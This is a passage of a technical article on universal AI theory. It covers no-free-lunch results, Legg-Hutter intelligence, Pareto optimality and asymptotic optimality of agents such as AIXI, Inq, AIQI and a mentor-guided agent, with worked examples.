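With equal weights, each action has an average reward of 0.5. With the unequal weights, action 1 averages 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and action 2 averages 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

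The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend the equal-weights result to much larger problems. David Wolpert published one about learning from examples in 1996, and he and William Macready published another about optimisation in 1997. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes the second, in which an optimiser looks for the highest value of an unknown function by testing one point at a time, never the same point twice. If we average over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values, with equal weights, no optimiser does better than random search. A program that moves towards higher values takes as long to find the maximum, on average, as one that moves towards lower values.

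The table of rewards shows why. Suppose action 1 has paid 1. Two tables remain possible, with equal weights. Action 2 pays 1 in one of them and 0 in the other, so the agent has learned nothing about action 2. With the unequal weights, the same observation would have lowered the probability that action 2 pays 1 from 0.3 to 1/7.

Everitt and colleagues give the exact condition for a no-free-lunch result, which Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint proved. Two functions must have the same weight if each value occurs equally often in both. In the table, only the two middle rows must have the same weight. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 also give each action an average of 0.5, even though a reward from action 1 now makes a reward from action 2 80% likely. The agent can't benefit from what it learns from action 1, because it has no choice left to make.

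An agent that collects rewards can usually repeat an action, so policies no longer all tie. Suppose the same table applies for two rounds. An agent that repeats a winning action and abandons a losing one expects 0.5 in the first round and 0.75 in the second, even with equal weights, while an agent that always takes action 1 expects 0.5 in both. All policies tie again only if we give equal weight to every possible environment, including those where the rewards change from round to round without any pattern, because each reward is then in effect a coin toss that doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

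By that standard, every agent does equally well, so none beats a perfect Bayesian. Accepting those weights also means accepting that past rewards don't help predict future ones, which is hard to believe of any world where people learn from experience.

### What a universal prior changes

Everitt and colleagues object that equal weights favour disorder, because nearly all functions are close to random. They suggest weighting each function by 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length of its shortest program, as in AIXI's prior. Some optimisers then do better than others if there are enough points to search. The number needed depends on the reference machine.

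The proof compares two functions that are each 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. One has its 1 at the first point, which takes only a few bits to describe, and the other has its 1 at a point with no short description. The two functions take each value the same number of times, but the function with the shorter description has the greater weight, so the condition for a no-free-lunch result fails.

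The advantage is limited. For any computable optimiser, a short program can simulate it on every function and select the one on which it does worst. The program's length does not depend on the number of points, so the weight of the worst function never falls below a fixed minimum. The average number of tests therefore grows in proportion to the number of points. The designer of an "evil" problem uses a similar method.

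Even the Bayes-optimal search, which is not computable, can't avoid this growth. If a function is 1 at a single point, testing any other point reveals almost nothing about where the 1 is. When every position is equally likely, finding it among 999 points takes 500 tests on average, whatever the method. These functions are all fairly simple, so the share of weight a universal prior gives them together does not shrink to zero as the search space grows.

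Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into these limits. If it takes 100 bits to describe an optimiser, the share of points it must test may be only about 2<sup>−100</sup>. The limits still allow one method to be far better than another in practice.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a weighted average as a measure of intelligence for agents in general. *Legg-Hutter intelligence* is a policy's value averaged over all computable environments, with the weights of a universal prior:

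$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}=V^{\pi}_{\xi}$$

The measure scores a policy by its value in the mixture, which is the quantity AIXI maximises. An AIXI that uses the same reference machine as the measure therefore gets the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI's optimality as the basis for the measure, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that AIXI is a good agent.

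If the agent and the measure use different machines, the agent's score can be almost anything, as Leike and Hutter prove in three corollaries. In Corollary 13, they keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a very bad policy, which brings its score as close as we like to the lowest possible.

In Corollary 14, they keep AIXI fixed and change the measure. Let a be the first action AIXI takes. An environment ν gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's first action is a, and a reward of 1 forever if it is anything else. The new measure gives ν a weight of 0.99 and the old mixture a weight of 0.01. Since values lie between 0 and 1, the scores are:

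$$\text{AIXI: } 0.99\times 0+0.01\times V\le 0.01$$

$$\text{any policy that starts differently: } 0.99\times 1+0.01\times V\ge 0.99$$

Here V is the policy's value in the old mixture. The environment ν is computable even though AIXI isn't, because a program for ν doesn't have to run AIXI. It only compares the agent's first action with one stored action. If there are two possible actions, there are two such programs, and one of them is correct even if nobody can tell which.

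AIXI loses here because its prior differs from the new measure's weights, not because it reasons badly. An AIXI that used those weights as its prior would start with a different action and score at least 0.99. The same method would work against any other agent that doesn't randomise its first action.

Under Corollary 15, for any computable policy, even one that does nothing, some measure gives that policy nearly the highest possible score. So if someone reports that a simple agent has a higher Legg-Hutter score than AIXI, we need to know which machine the score uses and which AIXI uses.

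We also learn little from the score about how an agent thinks. Leike and Hutter point out that a stored table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like by copying what AIXI would do for the first k steps. If the discount factor is 0.9, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1% of the total weight, so copying 44 steps gets the table within 0.01 of AIXI's score. With two possible percepts at each step, the table would need about 18 trillion entries.

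### Why dominance excludes nobody

Dominance compares policies in each environment separately, without weighting the environments. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Let π be any policy, however bad, and suppose that another policy π′ dominates it. Then π′ does better than π in some environment, so the two must act differently after some history that both can reach. Let h be the first such history, and let a be the action that π takes after it. Let μ be an environment that first produces the observations and rewards in h, whatever the agent does. After that, μ gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is a, and 0 forever otherwise.

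Both policies get the same rewards up to the end of h. After that, π gets the maximum reward and the rival gets nothing. For example, if they first differ at the third step and the discount factor is 0.9, π's value in μ is higher by 0.9² = 0.81. The rival does worse than π in μ, so it doesn't dominate π.

The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because μ's program stores only a finite history and a single action. μ also needs only finitely many internal states, so the result also holds for much smaller classes of environments.

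Dominance can exclude a choice when the list of possible worlds is short. In Demski's example with two possible worlds, a coin toss between the two risky options dominates the safe one. But if we add a third world in which the safe option yields 10 and the others yield nothing, the coin toss no longer dominates the safe option. The class of all computable environments contains a world like this for every policy and every rival.

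Therefore, no agent dominates AIXI over all computable environments, but no agent, including AIXI, dominates one that does nothing either. Anyone who claims to have found an agent that dominates a Bayesian must be considering a narrower class of environments, and how interesting the claim is depends on that class.

### Prediction in the long run

Judging an agent by whether it eventually does well everywhere may seem fairer, since an agent that knows nothing at first will make mistakes. No computable agent can meet this standard, even if it only has to make predictions. Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963.

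*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows more generally that for any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence on which it is wrong every time. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor on the bits so far and outputting the opposite of its prediction.

The sequence can look simple. Suppose a predictor guesses the bit that has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It begins by guessing 0, so the first bit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. Now there is a tie, so it guesses 0 and the third bit is 1. The sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A predictor that expects the bits to alternate would get nearly all of it right, but it would fail completely on a different sequence.

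No program can run a predictor based on a universal prior and output the opposite of what it predicts, because the predictor isn't computable. An agent needs more than good predictions, though, because what it sees depends on what it does.

### Two kinds of asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, give two definitions of long-run success. Let V* be the best value that any policy could get from the agent's present position. A policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment ν in the class,

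$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

as the time t increases, where h<sub>&lt;t</sub> is the history before step t. A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to 0.

An agent that makes a mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has made 11 mistakes by step 1,024, or about 1%. If its mistakes do no lasting harm and it otherwise acts optimally, it is weakly asymptotically optimal but not strongly so, because the mistakes never stop.

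Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that Bayesian agents stop exploring too early, whatever their prior.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how this happens. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward of 1, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... The discount factor is 0.9.

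At step 0, action 1 pays with probability 1/4. If it fails, the agent can take action 0 from then on. Trying it once is therefore worth at least

$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times 0.9\times 0.5=0.5875$$

which is more than the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. It now gives probability 102/103 to the possibility that action 1 never pays. Another attempt is worth at most

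$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\times 1\approx 0.455$$

so the agent takes action 0 forever. Taking action 0 tells it nothing new about action 1, so its probabilities don't change. By the same calculation, a failure at step 9 is already late enough to end all further attempts.

If action 1 starts giving reward at step 200, the Bayesian agent gets 0.5 a round forever, while an agent that kept trying action 1 would eventually get 1 a round. The prior gave the true environment a positive weight, but only about 1 in 81,000. The Bayesian agent does worse by the long-run standard, but by its own prior it was right to stop, because each further attempt meant giving up a certain reward for a very small chance of success.

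### Why a predictable agent must fail

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, can meet the stronger standard, strong asymptotic optimality, if the discount function is computable. Suppose "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop taking "down" many times in a row, because each long run would reduce its value. If the discount factor is 0.9, it must never take "down" three times in a row after some step T.

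Another environment behaves the same way until someone takes "down" three times in a row after step T. From the third "down" onwards, every "down" pays 1. The agent never finds this out and keeps getting at most 0.5, although always taking "down" would be worth 0.9² = 0.81, since only the first two rounds pay nothing.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, because a program can run the policy and reward any agent that acts differently. They construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for discount factors such as 0.9, but it is not computable.

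For some discount functions, no deterministic policy, computable or not, meets even the weak standard. One such function gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). At any step t, half the remaining weight lies beyond step 2t, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. To rule out a large reward at the end of a long detour, it would have to keep exploring for periods about as long as its whole past, which would take up too much of its time. A growing horizon helps a Bayesian agent in worlds where it can always recover from mistakes, but it can make long-run success impossible when the agent must handle every computable environment.

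### Agents that do converge

Some agents do better in the long run because they explore more than a Bayesian would. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an optimistic agent, which acts roughly as if the most favourable environment still possible were the real one. If only finitely many environments are possible, this agent eventually acts optimally at every step. A Bayesian agent may not, even if it gives each of those environments a positive weight.

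Thompson sampling and BayesExp, the exploring agents that can escape a dogmatic prior, are weakly asymptotically optimal. Thompson sampling works because the weight of the true environment never goes to 0. The agent therefore keeps picking that environment from time to time and acting optimally for it, while its tests rule out environments where it would expect more reward.

For several years, it was unclear whether any agent could meet the strong standard in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, showed that one could, provided its horizon stays bounded. They point out that the earlier impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. An agent that randomises can explore less and less often without ever stopping, for instance by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

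But occasional random actions are not enough. If an agent independently takes "down" with probability 1/t at each step, the chance of three in a row is about 1/t³. These chances add up to a finite number, so the agent may never find the hidden reward. The 2019 agent, Inq, instead plans *expeditions*, which are sequences of actions chosen to teach it as much as possible about its environment. Inq is more likely to follow an expedition when it expects to learn more from it. Under its prior, Inq has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to 0.

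A Bayesian never needs to randomise in standard environments, but an agent that has to do well eventually in every computable one does.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, come close to the strong standard with a different design. Their agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward it will get after each possible action, without modeling its environment. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except for a small fixed share of actions that it chooses at random. For any margin ε, AIQI can be set up so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best available. If ε is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, one random action in a thousand is rare enough. Kim and Lee note that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can achieve this for any ε below 1/4.

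AIQI's guarantee requires its predictor to give positive weight to the correct probabilities of AIQI's future rewards. This is demanding because those probabilities depend on what AIQI itself will do. Kim and Lee meet the condition with a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device that Meulemans and colleagues also use.

AIXI keeps one advantage over AIQI when some other policy produced the history so far. A policy is *self-optimising* if its value approaches the best available even then. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimising for a given class of environments and a given source of histories, then AIXI with a prior over that class is too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes isn't, because it may learn what its actions were worth under the other policy instead of what they would be worth under its own.

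In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed the proposed standards and what was wrong with each. Most of their verdicts still hold:

| Standard | Verdict in 2015 | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | Requires knowing the environment in advance | Still holds |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it | Still holds |
| Highest Legg-Hutter score | Depends on the machine | Still holds |
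| Self-optimising | Does not apply to all computable environments | Still holds |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | Impossible | Possible for agents that randomise and have a bounded horizon |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | BayesExp meets it, AIXI does not | Thompson sampling also meets it |

### Learning everything can be fatal

Both kinds of asymptotic optimality compare the agent with the best policy from its present position, even if its own mistakes put it there. In the earlier Left/Right example, the Bayesian always goes Left because Right might bring zero reward forever. An optimistic agent goes Right. If Right does bring zero reward forever, no policy could do better from that position, so the agent counts as optimal.

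The optimistic agent therefore meets the long-run standard whether or not the threat is real, while the Bayesian fails to meet it if the threat is empty. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this problem when they introduced their definitions, and considered it unavoidable for learning agents in worlds where some mistakes are permanent.

Cohen and colleagues later showed that the problem affects every asymptotically optimal agent if the real environment offers no way to get nearly the maximum reward forever. Suppose a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries something dangerous several times and then stops. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen, but gives a reward of 1 forever after one more try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop. It must keep trying every computable course of action for as long as the opportunity keeps arising.

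If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, and approaches 0 with further attempts. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally also destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker version for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. AIQI's fixed share of random actions would have a similar effect, because any sequence of actions that remains available will eventually occur by chance.

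Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to avoid an experiment it judges too dangerous. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it very unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never find out without taking the risk. AIXI's failure to converge is only weak evidence that it chooses badly, because an agent that beats it in the long run may have done so by taking risks that AIXI had good reason to refuse.

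They propose a more modest standard that compares the agent with a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action instead, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more from the result. If its horizon is bounded and its prior gives positive weight to both the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. In a simple test environment with permanent mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee got more reward than the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. But matching a weak mentor doesn't guarantee good performance. If the mentor in a bandit problem never leaves an arm that gives a reward of 0.2, Mentee may never find out that another arm gives 0.9.
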